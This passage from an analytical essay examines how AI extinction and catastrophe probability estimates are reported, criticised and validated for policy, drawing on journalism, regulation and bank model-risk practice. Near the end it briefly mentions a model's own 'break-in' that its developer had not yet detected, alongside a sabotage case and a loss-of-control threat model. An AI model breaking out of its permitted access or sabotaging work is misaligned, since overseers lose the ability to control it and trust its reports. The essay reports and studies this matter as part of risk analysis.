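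Journalists changed the claim as they reported it. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, said Anthropic researchers' warnings acknowledged a "non-zero chance," a phrase that also covers one in a billion. Shendruk, criticising the estimate, quoted it correctly but then restated it as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. If the risk is spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same risk over four years is about 2.6% a year.

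The event being described also changed. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control. People could lose control of AI without dying out, and Christiano's phrase contains no number. Scribner's article on extinction included a chart of experts' estimates of "catastrophic" harm, some as high as 21.5%. In the survey behind the chart, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses qualified as a catastrophe. Shendruk defined "p(doom)" as the probability of extinction and listed 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but Scribner described the same range as Amodei's estimate of a catastrophic outcome.

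A reader who saw all three articles could easily conclude that several sources had confirmed Hubinger's figure, although none of them had tested it.

The reporters acknowledged the uncertainty. Scribner wrote that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had recently given odds of 10–20% but also called such figures a "wild guess." But a caveat doesn't remove a number's effect on readers. *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, a chapter in the National Academies' 2008 bioterrorism review, notes that patients are more willing to have a procedure described as 99% safe than one described as having a 1% chance of complications, and that there may be no neutral way to present a risk. Hubinger could have expressed the same belief as a chance of less than 90% that humanity survives the decade.

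### Whether policy can use such numbers

Shendruk calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and relies partly on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their 2024 essay argues that such probabilities are too unreliable for policy. Insurers can count past accidents, and scientists can sometimes calculate a risk from a well-tested theory. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no such theory, so estimates depend on forecasters' judgment, and nobody can measure how good that judgment is for events of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

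Their argument against treating any single figure as a measurement is strong, but Shendruk goes too far when she claims that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters clearly beat the public on resolved questions, and combining forecasts, which she dismisses, also improved accuracy. Nobody knows whether either advantage holds for forecasts of extinction.

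One reply is that people who leave out the number are still making a judgment, and that a number would show where they disagree, even when nobody can say who is right. Christiano's "meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 40%, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment risk is consistent with Hubinger's estimate for the decade.

Another reply is that any decision implies an estimate. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. It is worth buying if:

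0.1 × P(catastrophe) × $1 trillion > $1 billion

The safeguard is worth its cost if the probability of the harm is above 1%. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower, even if he or she refuses to name a figure.

But the decision only requires knowing whether the probability is above the break-even point. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, at 0.12%, and the worried participants, at 20%, would disagree about the $1 billion safeguard. If it cost $100 million, the break-even probability would be 0.1%, and both sides should buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for cheap measures like this, but it doesn't help with expensive ones, such as a long pause in AI development. The calculation also assumes that the safeguard would cut the risk by a tenth, which may be as hard to test as the risk itself.

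In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. He compares the debate to layers, with the objections that occur to people first at the bottom, then the standard answers to them, then the replies to those answers, and so on. In early 2025 his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now places his earlier objections in the bottom layer and says he is too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

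This approach lets readers find the step they disagree with, which a bare percentage does not. It isn't a test, though. Gowers says that even his own thoughts are probably standard, so if he reached the same conclusion as the people he had read, the agreement would be weak evidence.

He uses one number, in a hypothetical. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Nobody has measured how much such research reduces the risk. But the conclusion hardly depends on the figure, since a reduction of one in a million would still save about 8,000 lives on average. It depends much more on whether the research would reduce the risk at all, because an increase of the same size would lead to as many deaths. When the stakes are this large, almost any reduction in risk, however small, seems to justify almost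 any precaution, so the reasons for expecting a precaution to work matter more than the size of the estimate.

### Exact definitions and undefined methods

Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. After an incident, investigators can measure the harm against these thresholds by counting the victims and adding up the damage. The law sets no numerical threshold for probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material."

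The EU code of practice calls for a risk estimate, but Jackson and colleagues note that neither the code nor the California law defines the methods. Neither specifies what would count as validating an estimate. Two developers could put the annual risk from very similar models at 0.05% and 5%, and a regulator could not use either set of rules to decide which estimate to believe.

An exact definition can also make an estimate look more exact than it is. If a developer reports a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe "as defined by law," readers may assume the 0.8% is as precise as the law's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, even though the law requires no particular evidence for the estimate.

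### Ranges, records and advance predictions

A range with reasons is better than a single figure, but the range may leave out model error, as with SaferAI's simulations. The National Academies describe DHS bioterrorism charts that showed a range for each pathogen, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Those ranges did not account for the chance that the model treated attackers incorrectly. Reporting a range is more honest when the report also lists what the range leaves out.

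Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping a record of every assumption, with the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are. Maintainers would revise the model when evidence undermined an assumption, for instance after a much more capable AI system appeared or someone documented a new kind of attack. The 2012 Kansas assessment assumed improvements in disease surveillance and emergency response that officials hoped to have in place by 2020. If such a record had listed that assumption and its date, anyone could have checked in 2020 whether the estimate still applied.

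Registering predictions in advance stops forecasters from reinterpreting a failure later, as OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour showed. Someone with a ten-year estimate can register predictions about earlier events. Suppose a forecaster who puts extinction at 10% gives a certain warning sign a 25% chance of appearing by the end of 2028, and a sceptic gives it 2%. If the sign appears by then, the evidence favours the forecaster by 12.5 to 1; if not, it favours the sceptic by only 1.3 to 1. Either result is evidence about their views of the path to disaster, but leaves the last step untested.

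Modellers can also say how their numbers shouldn't be used, as SaferAI did when it warned against basing decisions on its exact figures. Such a warning works only if the people using the numbers follow it. DHS could choose which of the bioterrorism committee's recommendations to accept, but in the Kansas case it couldn't commit construction money until the reviewers had finished.

### Validators who did not build the model

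Banks have a more permanent arrangement, set out in guidance that US regulators issued in 2011. It said that people who neither build nor use a bank's model should validate it, and that they need the competence, incentives and influence to challenge it effectively. The bioterrorism committee had the competence but little influence. Independence from a model's builders also doesn't make a validator neutral or correct. The committee's incentives were open to question, because DHS pointed out that its chair, Gregory Parnell, had been promoting one of the recommended alternatives at conferences. A poll of risk analysts that DHS commissioned also suggested that experts disagreed about the committee's main objection.

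Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted AI developers to produce a basic risk model and outside evaluators to challenge it using their own information. An organisation that advises a developer shouldn't later audit that developer. The paper also suggests assigning evaluators at random, so that developers can't choose a lenient one, and protecting developers who disclose a danger in good faith before they have fixed it. Trusted technical bodies would see details too dangerous to publish. Some participants liked the idea of an international body modelled on the UN's climate panel, but noted that governments have pressed that panel to understate risks.

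Outside validators still depend on what a developer knows about its own systems. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage case, for example, the company did not yet know about the January break-in by its own model. Giving validators a right to inspect raw records would help more than giving them a right to comment on a finished report.

Bank validators also have outcome data that AI validators lack. If a bank's model predicts that losses will exceed a certain limit on 1% of trading days, validators can check that prediction against about 250 days of results every year. The Kansas reviewers had no outbreaks to count, but they found the unsupported error rates, the false assumption of independence and the wrong kind of earthquake by reading the assessment closely. Evaluators could examine an AI risk model in the same way before any catastrophe occurs.
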